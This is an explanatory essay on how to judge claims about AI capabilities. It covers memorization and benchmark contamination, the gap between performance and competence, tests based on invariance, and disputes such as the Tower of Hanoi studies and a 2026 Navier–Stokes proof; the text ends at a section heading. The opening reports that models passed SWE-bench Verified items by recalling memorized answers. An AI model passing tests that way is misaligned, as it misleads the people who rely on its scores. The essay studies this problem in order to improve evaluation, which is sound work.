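# Setting evidential thresholds for AI capability claims before the results come in

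## What a capability claim says, and why passed tests fail to settle it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a kind of task, including cases nobody has yet given it. The claim may be modest, such as "this model can add two-digit numbers", or bolder, such as "this model can repair faults in software it has never seen". Developers, investors and regulators act on such claims, and most of the evidence for them comes from tests. But a test covers only some of the cases, so two people can accept the same score and still disagree about the claim. One remedy is to set an evidential threshold by writing down, before the results come in, what result would be enough to accept or reject the claim.

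Disputes over capability claims tend to begin with a test that a system should pass only if it can generalize, that is, handle cases unlike those it has met. When a system passes, critics answer that it relied on stored training material. They call this memorization, a word that covers several charges of different strength. Sometimes they are plainly right. In early 2026, evaluators at OpenAI gave the company's model GPT-5.2 an item from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software for models to repair. To pass, the model had to add a parameter with a particular name that appeared in neither the task description nor the code. GPT-5.2 added it, and its written reasoning mentioned remembering something similar from a later version of the project. According to Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese article on why progress is getting harder to measure, OpenAI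 then found traces of memorized items in several leading models, both its own and competitors', and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

When a system fails a test, its defenders likewise dispute the result, by blaming the tester. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) gave this reply its best-known form shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Most of the time when GPT-3 failed, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. In a longer essay, Gwern compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives a hostile child an IQ test and takes the score seriously. Blaming the tester is also sometimes justified. Huxiu reports that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified items that models kept failing and found material faults in 59.4% of them, including hidden checks for features missing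 from the task description.

A 2025 dispute involved both replies. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one; N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, began to collapse at seven or eight disks. It argued that they had not simply run out of room to write, because with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40, well within the limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) then reported that the same models did very well with fifteen disks when the prompt requested a short program instead of a list of moves, though on too few trials for firm statistics. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the original study's prompts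 for another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution.

A sceptic could reply in turn that the Tower of Hanoi is a stock exercise in programming courses, so a model might produce a correct program for it from memory. The main problem with the exchange was that the two sides had not agreed on a claim. Writing out hundreds of moves without error and producing the rule that generates them are different abilities, and a model could have either without the other.

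### How a model gets a score

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. It takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters over huge quantities of text so that the token that actually came next scores higher. Developers usually then train the model further on human judgements of its answers. To produce text, a separate program picks a token according to the scores, adds it to the list and repeats the process.

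A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, often by the percentage that match a stored key. Benchmark questions can end up in a system's training data because both come largely from the same public internet. Researchers call this contamination. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, how the program picks tokens, and the other software around the model. The benchmark researcher Moritz Hardt considers these "standardized tests" fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

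### Task families, performance and competence

A capability claim covers a task family, meaning all the cases the claim applies to, and any test samples only part of it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) writes such a claim as f|_A ≈ g, meaning that the model f behaves approximately like the function g on inputs in domain A. For addition, g is the sum and A might be all pairs of two-digit numbers. The paper also distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. One genuine success refutes a claim of total absence, but a claim of robust presence requires success across the breadth of A.

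Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built one such family of problems. Each problem describes a line of people in shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", followed by a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A generator can make the line 4 people long or 1,024, and can restate "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy", without changing the rule needed to solve the problem. A claim that a model can apply the rule is a claim about all of these problems.

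Experiments on analogies show how much a sample of test problems can mislead. A 2023 study found that GPT-3 beat or nearly matched people on four sets of analogy problems, including letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of her keynote at a 2025 machine-learning conference, describes a follow-up. She and Martha Lewis set the same kind of puzzle in an invented alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before. GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did substantially worse. The original scores were accurate, but they supported a claim about a narrower set of problems than analogies in general.

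Failed tests can also mislead, because a system's performance (what a tester observed) can fall short of its competence (what it can do). The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 to describe speakers who know a language's grammar but still stumble over sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstood the question. For language models, a common example is counting the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the failure to a limit of perception that implies little about reasoning.

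The gap can be large. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 the same ordering problems several times, varying how much reasoning it wrote out before answering. On the problems in their original wording, it answered 77.1% correctly with no written reasoning and 99.9% correctly at the highest reasoning setting. Reporting only the lower figure would have described that test accurately but understated what the model could do.

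People can use the distinction to explain away any result. If any failure may hide competence and any success may come from hidden memorization, no result counts for or against a capability claim. Anyone who uses the distinction therefore needs to explain when a failure is excusable and when a success is genuine.

### An analysis of "can"

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the most developed account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They define the model as its parameters and architecture alone. They treat the prompt, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and the procedure for picking output as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase.

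They begin with a view that they attribute to most practitioners: a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does X. On this view, a model that fails with a bad prompt may still have the capability, because it might succeed under other conditions. But a model can also meet this standard when its success is coincidental. Suppose Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen every one of these vases before, with its label. He can recognize the vases, but we don't know whether he can detect a forgery. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's answer will be correct, but nobody would say it added the numbers.

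Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition taken from an old philosophical analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Their version is roughly as follows.

> A model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, and reliably across questions about X, an output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at X.

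They use "trying" as shorthand for the clause about explanation, without implying inner effort. They also propose a behavioural check. An output is directed at X if it changes when a tester alters something relevant to X but not when the tester alters something irrelevant. If a model is adding, its output should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "+" becomes "plus". The model instructed to output 57 fails this check because its output does not change with the number. A model that recites answers from a contaminated benchmark also fails once the tester moves to an unseen item.

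The testing procedure follows from the definition. The tester generates many questions and decides in advance how to check whether the model is trying to answer them. The tester then runs the questions under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that fails the check, and measures the success rate among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under any set of conditions, it has the capability.

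Harding and Sharadin acknowledge three limits. No behavioural check can separate two abilities that always produce identical behaviour. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost nothing irrelevant to vary. Finally, safety training could work so well that no prompt ever gets a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin point to a possible fix for this last problem, which is to require that some route to success be practically available, meaning that the model assigns it a fair probability.

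The analysis is harder to apply when a model seems to succeed only with a special prompt, as GPT-3 did. Critics had noticed that it gave serious answers to nonsense questions. A user then found that it seemed to tell sense from nonsense when the prompt instructed it to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a version of this prompt with three added examples and the option of answering "I don't know". GPT-3 now sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to many easy ones. When Davis reran some of the questions with the user's exact prompt, GPT-3 still rejected the meaningful questions it had rejected before, and it gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know".

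Whether GPT-3 could tell nonsense questions from meaningful ones depends on how its mistakes are classified. Its need for a special prompt is not an objection by itself, since the analysis requires only that some conditions work. When a tester replaces a nonsense question with a meaningful one and the model still rejects it, a critic will count a failed attempt. A defender can argue that the model wasn't trying to sort the questions, because its output did not respond to a relevant change, and that the tester should discard the result. The critic would conclude that GPT-3 was unreliable, while the defender would exclude the errors and keep the successes. The definition alone does not settle this disagreement, so it matters that Harding and Sharadin want the check for trying fixed before the test. They also warn that evidence weakens as the range of questions on which a model "tries" narrows.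 Davis's examples are few, but they count against reliable sorting with those prompts.

Failed tests do not rule out success with some other prompt. The analysis makes a capability easy to establish in principle, since one good set of conditions is enough, and close to impossible to deny, since a denial covers every prompt that anyone might write. A usable denial has to state how much elicitation was done, meaning the effort testers spent on prompts, tools and settings to bring out the system's best performance. Harding and Sharadin suggest that one possible measure is the computing budget a tester needs to draw the ability out by further training.

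### Turing's list and Tesler's theorem

Both replies are older than language models. Turing (1950), which proposed the imitation game, described a group of objections called "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who made them granted that machines could do what they had done so far, but claimed that no machine would ever do X. X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and guessed that they relied on induction. They had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and built for narrow purposes, and concluded that machines must be like that.

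Turing also noticed that when someone meets the challenge by describing how a machine could do X, listeners are unimpressed because the method, being mechanical, seems "rather base". He wrote that an oral examination serves to discover whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he imagined an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet it had written. Follow-up questions that the candidate could not have prepared for are still the natural way to check for memorization.

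The habit of downgrading an achievement once a machine has managed it is now called the AI effect. It is usually summed up by a remark from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who is quoted as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In his *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and gives his actual words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The the popular version is about the name of a research field, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and must therefore find another name for anything a machine or an animal can do.

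Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, gives several examples. People stopped treating chess as a proxy for thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 to little public notice. Tesler's theorem describes this habit well, but it does not show that each downgrading was a mistake. People who had thought that only a general intelligence could play grandmaster chess learned from Deep Blue that they were wrong, so they reasonably stopped treating chess as evidence of general intelligence. The theorem does expose a standard that no machine could meet. If "intelligence" means whatever machines have not yet done, no test result can bear on whether a machine has it.

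### The parts of an evidential threshold

To settle such a dispute with a threshold, the people setting it must specify the task family, the test conditions, the score, the comparison group and the conclusion that follows. If they leave any of these out, someone can fill it in after the result to suit the verdict they prefer.

Naming the task family requires deciding what the claim is. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, separates criteria, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from constructs, which it cannot, such as intelligence. A model that does well at arithmetic can serve as a calculator, but its score is only weak evidence of its intelligence. Anyone who sets a threshold for a construct must also argue that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it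 is named after.

The choice of family and score can reverse a verdict without any change in the data. If someone had set a threshold of 75% for the claim that GPT-4.1 can apply the ordering rule, without saying 75% of what, the figures Jiang and Zhai report could be used either to accept or to reject the claim.

| Criterion applied to GPT-4.1 | Result | Verdict at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| "Front/behind", original wording, 1,024 people | 77.5% | Accept |
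| "Front/behind", correct in both wordings, 1,024 people | 56.8% | Reject |
| "Front/behind", original wording, all lengths together | 93.1% | Accept |
| "Left/right", original wording, all lengths together | 70.9% | Reject |

The conditions include the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and how much reasoning the model may write out. Changing only the amount of reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 77.1% to 99.9%. For a claim that a system cannot do something, the conditions must also include how hard the testers will look for a prompt that works.

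A score needs a baseline, such as the 50% that guessing gives on a yes-or-no test. Comparisons with people are often made under unequal conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while a model gets only the question. For comparisons between models, Harding and Sharadin argue against giving every model the same prompt, since a prompt that suits one may hamper another. They would compare each model under the conditions in which it performs best, excluding any in which the prompt gives the answer away.

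A claim also needs a conclusion, the part people most often leave out. It has to cover failure as well as success, and how reliable a success must be depends on what is at stake. For a harmful capability, as Harding and Sharadin remark, a single success in any setting may be cause for concern, whereas a single correct answer would not be reason enough to buy a calculator. For the ordering task, a full statement might read as follows, with illustrative numbers. The family is lines of 4 to 128 people, in both vocabularies. The model works at its highest reasoning setting, without outside tools, and the testers may try twenty prompts on practice problems before choosing one. If it answers both wordings correctly in at least 95% of pairs at every length, and does no worse than adults with the same instructions and a pencil, all parties will accept that it can apply the rule over that range. If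 it falls below 80% at any length, they will accept that it cannot do so reliably under those conditions. Any other result leaves the claim open.

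## What critics mean by memorization

Critics who attribute a model's success to memorization can mean at least five things. One exercise in MBPP, a public benchmark of short Python programming tasks, requires a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. A model that writes a correct function may have been trained on this exact exercise and its answer. It may have been trained on the same problem in other words. It may have learned a standard pattern for such functions and filled in the names. It may have combined procedures it learned separately, such as looping over a list and making a function call itself. Or it may have been trained on so many list exercises that every new one resembles several old ones.

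Each charge predicts failure on different problems, so different results would refute it.

| Meaning | What the model has stored | Where it should fail | What would refute the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The test item and its answer, word for word | Items written after training ended | Equal success on new items of the same kind |
| Recall of near-copies | An item with the same solution in different words | Items whose solution appears nowhere in the training data | Equal success on items for which a thorough search finds no near-copy |
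| Template filling | A fixed pattern with slots for names and numbers | Items with familiar wording but a different structure | Correct answers when the structure changes |
| Recombination | Separate procedures, which it can join in new orders | Items that need a step missing from the training data | A solution with a step that specialists cannot trace to earlier work |
| Dense coverage | Practice items so numerous that any test item lies close to several | Neighbouring types of task without practice data | Equal success on a type of task for which the developer had no practice data |

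### Verbatim recall

Researchers usually test for verbatim recall by prompting a model with the opening of a passage from its training data. If the model continues the passage word for word, they call the passage extractable. For example, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a passage as memorized if a model given the passage's first 32 tokens produces the next 32 exactly.

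A match on its own proves little, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. An earlier method treated a quotation as memorized if a tester could find a prompt, shorter than the quotation, that made the model produce it. The method had worked on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and Cooper and colleagues repeated that result with Llama 2 13B. They then got the same model to produce a line of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

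Their remedy is to compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. The tester scores each passage by the probability the model assigns to its continuation, using the same kind of prompt throughout. With N unseen passages and an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the Kth-highest score among them, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. With 999 unseen passages and a rate of 1%, a training passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest unseen passage. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α only if the tester fixes the rate and the procedure without reference to the scores, and if the two sets of passages are alike.

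Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Given 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly in 7.54% of cases. The false-alarm rate, which they estimated from entries dated after training ended, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. Longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorization. For continuations of 50 tokens, the model's rate fell to 0.74% and the false-alarm rate to 0.04%.

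A model can also retain too faint a trace of a passage to recite it. Cooper and colleagues scored every 50-token stretch of four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, comparing each book with a later one by the same author. They excluded places where the later book quoted older sources, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* novel. No remaining stretch of the later books had a probability above 10^−21, and for some books the maximum was far lower. If a passage counts as memorized when it is more probable than every remaining stretch of the comparison book, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet producing a continuation with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, the model would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the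 book word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that exceed the comparison probability and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

A model that cannot recite a test question may still have retained something of it, so a developer cannot rule out memorization by showing that the model fails to recite the benchmark. The model's results on new questions are better evidence.

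### With and without the item

Counterfactual memorization measures how much better a model does on an item because that item was in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define it in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*.

> mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Researchers trained 400 small language models on each of three collections of text. Each model received a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models trained on any given document and 300 did not. A document's score was the share of its tokens predicted correctly by models that had trained on it, minus the share for models that had not. One announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a difference of 65 percentage points. A news story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. A stock-market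 bulletin scored only 0.04 because many others differed from it only in the company and the figures, so models that had not trained on it learned the wording from those.

The bulletin's low score points to a weakness in using the measure to argue about capability. If a benchmark question has fifty near-copies in the training data, removing one of them changes little, so the question scores low even though the critic is right. To test the critic's charge, an experimenter would have to remove all fifty, or every task of that type, and retrain the model.

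With large commercial models, even removing single items from the training data and retraining is too expensive. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs no retraining. The metric divides the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after many other openings. "John Doe" is likely after "The murder was committed by", but the ratio stays modest because the name is a common placeholder and fairly likely after other openings too. In a small check on 50 passages, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. In the largest Llama and OPT models studied, between 55% and 90% of the passages that older methods would label as memorized turned out to be common text.

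Even for a single model, the definition of memorization can change the result. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied three definitions to the same training runs. The first used a fixed cut-off for how well the model predicts a string. The second used the performance of a model that had not trained on the string, and the third, which was stricter, used the best performance that such a model reached at any point. The three definitions gave contradictory answers about when the model memorized strings and in what order.

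### How much a model can store

A critic might suspect that a large model simply stores its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits. They measured how much a model had stored by calculating how many fewer bits it would take to encode the strings with the model's help. As they enlarged the dataset, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 such strings.

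Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of that text. The rate varies between designs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with another family of small models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Applying either figure to a large model is an extrapolation, but at either rate the model would have far too little capacity to store all its training data.

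A model with limited total storage may still retain a particular item. The answer key to a test of 500 questions with four options each takes up 1,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would fill fewer than 300 parameters, plus those needed to recognize the questions.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to improve on text it had not seen. One theory is that a model without room to store items separately has to share information between them. With enough training text, models completed passages from their training data no more often than unseen passages, and Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining correct completions to generalization. Cooper and colleagues think this conclusion is too strong. The supposedly unseen passages may have had near-copies in the training data, and failing to find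 memorization with one prompting method does not show that other methods would also fail.

### Near-copies

Much of the evidence on near-copies comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They searched all the data from the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open model, and a 1% sample of the rest of its training data. A program picked the items closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged which were duplicates. They found duplicates for every MBPP problem, including the list-flattening exercise, and for 76% of a set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

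Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to about 87%, and it rose just as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data. Its score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed near 28%. They call this shallow generalization, meaning improvement across one benchmark that does not extend to related ones. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed in duplicates at a rate estimated from Olmo's actual training data. Models trained on this mix still scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the questions without duplicates than models trained on clean data.

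If the model had only recalled near-copies, it should have improved mainly on the questions with duplicates. It improved equally on the other half, which suggests that it had learned something about MuSR questions in general and supports the broader charge of dense coverage. But the evidence for that charge is mixed. Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on TrueDetective from the start, so the flat result may only mean that the test was too hard. And when Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on duplicates of MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%.

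Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they look for indirect signs of memorization. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They searched the web for 513 questions and judged 13.8% contaminated because much of the wording and the correct answer appeared in the results. They also reworded 100 questions, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the questions described their subjects indirectly. Finally, they hid a word or a wrong answer and asked six models to restore it, which flagged 72.5% of the questions on average.

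The last figure is hard to interpret because a model can often guess a missing word from the context, and some sets of answers follow a pattern that reveals the missing one. Reddy M and Karmakar did not run the same check on questions that the models could not have seen, which is the kind of baseline that Cooper and colleagues recommend. Without it, nobody can tell how many questions were flagged only because the models guessed well.

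### Templates, recombination and practice

A model fills in a template when it has learned a fixed pattern and supplies new details. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction. A model can reconstruct text such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" perfectly by continuing the pattern, even if it has never seen the passage. They distinguish this from reciting text that occurs many times in the training data and recollecting text that the model has seen only a few times. They studied models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the smallest reconstructed text almost as well as the largest. But recollected text grew from 4.5% of all memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest.

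*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) uses a looser test based on grammar. It counts a passage as memorized in style if the model's continuation has the same sequence of parts of speech as the original, even where the words differ. This can catch a model repeating a sentence from its training data with synonyms or different numbers, such as a property listing with a new rent.

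Some templates are also correct rules, such as counting upwards in hexadecimal, the example from Prashanth and colleagues. A critic who says a model only fills in templates therefore needs to say where the template stops working, for instance on a problem that keeps its familiar wording but has a different answer.

Critics who say a model only recombines its training data accept that it can solve new problems, provided that the data contains every step. There is no standard measure of recombination. In principle, a tester could list the procedures in an open training set and write problems that require a missing one, but the list would be enormous. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a related view, approximate retrieval, which holds that some outputs are blends of training documents, weighted by how similar each document is to the prompt. Their results give little support to a simple version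 of this view. When they trained Olmo 3 on the items most similar to MBPP problems, excluding duplicates, its score hardly changed.

Critics who make the broadest charge, dense coverage, argue that the developer has supplied so much practice on a type of task that no test item of that type is really new. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has made this complaint about practice data for ARC-AGI-2. The charge is increasingly plausible because developers now often deliberately produce reworded training problems in bulk. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend checking for dense coverage with a second benchmark from the same field, chosen so that the model scores well above chance. If a model improves on the original benchmark but not on the second, it has probably learned something narrower than the ability in question.

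### Where the word stops predicting

A medical student who works through thousands of old exam questions has also practiced a type of task extensively. She recites some facts, follows standard patterns and combines procedures she was taught. If all of this is memorization, then so is most education, and the word no longer helps predict where a model will fail. Zhang and colleagues borrow a narrower idea from psychology, which separates episodic memory of particular events from semantic memory of general knowledge, such as grammar and facts. They want language models to acquire semantic memory and avoid the episodic kind, so a critic who objects to both is no longer describing a defect.

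The broader charges can still be true, and sometimes they matter a great deal. Medical schools have long experience of students who pass their exams and then treat patients unlike those in the questions. Nobody has comparable experience with a new model, so its exam score is weaker evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar case. In the MuSR experiment, a buyer who wanted help with other kinds of detective puzzles would have learned little from a gain of 20 points. The objection that a model has only practised this type of task is serious when the critic can name related tasks on which the model will do badly.

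Defenders can reply that a model doesn't need to generalize much if its developer supplies practice for every common task. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that such a model could be useful, but they answer that developers should then say openly that they no longer separate training material from test material, and that doing well on tasks that fall between practised cases may not mean doing well on tasks beyond them. They also warn against reading their results as a debunking, because they consider the benchmark gains real, though partly shallow.

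### New theorems as a test

A model that proves a theorem nobody has proved before cannot be reciting the proof. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published such a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that they do, under a smooth outside force, and the company checked the proof in the programming language Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the system had already settled a similar question, without an outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

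These proofs rule out verbatim recall. They also rule out near-copies, unless someone's unpublished work had reached the model. Three other objections remain, and each needs its own test.

Blind search cannot explain the result, although sceptics can say that the system searched until it found something. About 10,000 agents, which are running copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages, worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. But even with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, there are about 10^99 possible strings of 30 tokens, and a proof is much longer, so the agents must have been good at choosing what to try. Sceptics could more plausibly say that such systems succeed only with huge budgets,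 or only where they can easily check their progress. Researchers could test this by giving a system a list of open problems at several budgets, including some problems without an automatic check. OpenAI's effort does not supply a success rate, because the company moved agents off the other prize problems once the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look promising.

The charge of recombination is better supported. Quanta Magazine traces the proof to a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them into a solution that reaches infinite speed. The force acting on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so their result did not solve the prize problem. OpenAI's system supplied the missing step by finding a similar sequence whose combined force was smooth. Its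 agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have consulted the published papers. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

So the Navier–Stokes proof did build on existing work, as a human proof along the same lines would have. To show that the missing step was also recombination, a critic would have to trace it to earlier work. A more direct test would be to train a model without the relevant papers, remove them from the stored web pages, and give it the same problem. If the system failed, the critic could reasonably predict that such systems will get stuck on problems for which nobody has worked out a strategy.

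The remaining objection is that there was undisclosed human input. OpenAI does disclose that its staff steered the agents a fair amount. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, showed them the Euler result, and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. The dispute concerns Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They had spent about a year applying the Madrid method with help from AI models. Scientific American reports that by August 15 they had used it to prove that the Euler equations can also produce infinite speeds. Their version allowed an outside force.

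OpenAI began its own effort on September 1, after hearing a rumour that it later linked to the pair. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports Buckmaster's allegation that the company learned of their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied that their work had any influence. He said that OpenAI's system had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof does follow a similar method to theirs. If he is right about the Euler proof, it is harder to explain as borrowing than the Navier–Stokes proof.

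Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's models, so their ideas might have reached the new system through its training data. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely.

OpenAI offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used, which would help establish what its staff told the agents. An independent examiner could also search the training data for the pair's ideas and repeat the effort with a model trained without user data. Even then, OpenAI's staff would have started with a rumour that someone had solved a problem of this kind, which is useful when deciding where to send 10,000 agents. A test without that advantage would need problems on which nobody is rumoured to have made progress.

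## What invariance would show

A model that has memorized the answer to a problem, or a pattern that fits its usual wording, should do worse when the details change. Testers can check this by changing the surface details of problems the model solves, while keeping their structure, and then retesting the model. If it does equally well, its performance is invariant under that change, and the size of any drop is called the gap.

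> gap = score on the original problems − score on the changed problems

The method is older than computers. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Many scientists believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried questioners who did not know the answers. This did not change the arithmetic, but Hans could no longer solve the problems, because he had been watching people's faces for a sign to stop tapping.

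A gap of zero is not enough to support a capability claim. A model that gets everything wrong also has a gap of zero, so the original score must be well above what guessing would give. Equal scores can also hide instability. A model that solves 80 of 100 problems both before and after the change may have solved as few as 60 of them in both versions. Testers should therefore count the problems that a model solves both ways, as Jiang and Zhai did with their ordering problems.

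### Which changes are fair

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w stands for the conditions under which the solver works. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. A tester can change x by picking new numbers, or change w by moving from base 10 to base 9. In base 9, columns carry at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. The solver still adds each column and carries.

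| Change | What stays the same | A claim it could test | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | The steps of the solution | The model can solve this type of word problem | The sums may get harder |
| An irrelevant sentence | The correct answer | The model can pick out the facts it needs | Readers may assume the sentence matters |
| A reordered alphabet | The relation between two strings | The model can find analogies in unfamiliar material | The solver has to look up positions in a list |
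| Another number base | The method of adding and carrying | The model can add in any base | The answers may have more digits |
| A rarer chess position | The rules of the game | The model can apply the rules to any position | More pieces may be under attack |

The claim determines which changes are fair. A pocket calculator that cannot work in base 9 is not defective, because its maker only promised decimal arithmetic. The same failure would count against a claim that a model has grasped addition in general. Anyone proposing a list of changes therefore has to explain why the claim covers each one, preferably before seeing which ones the model fails.

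### School arithmetic

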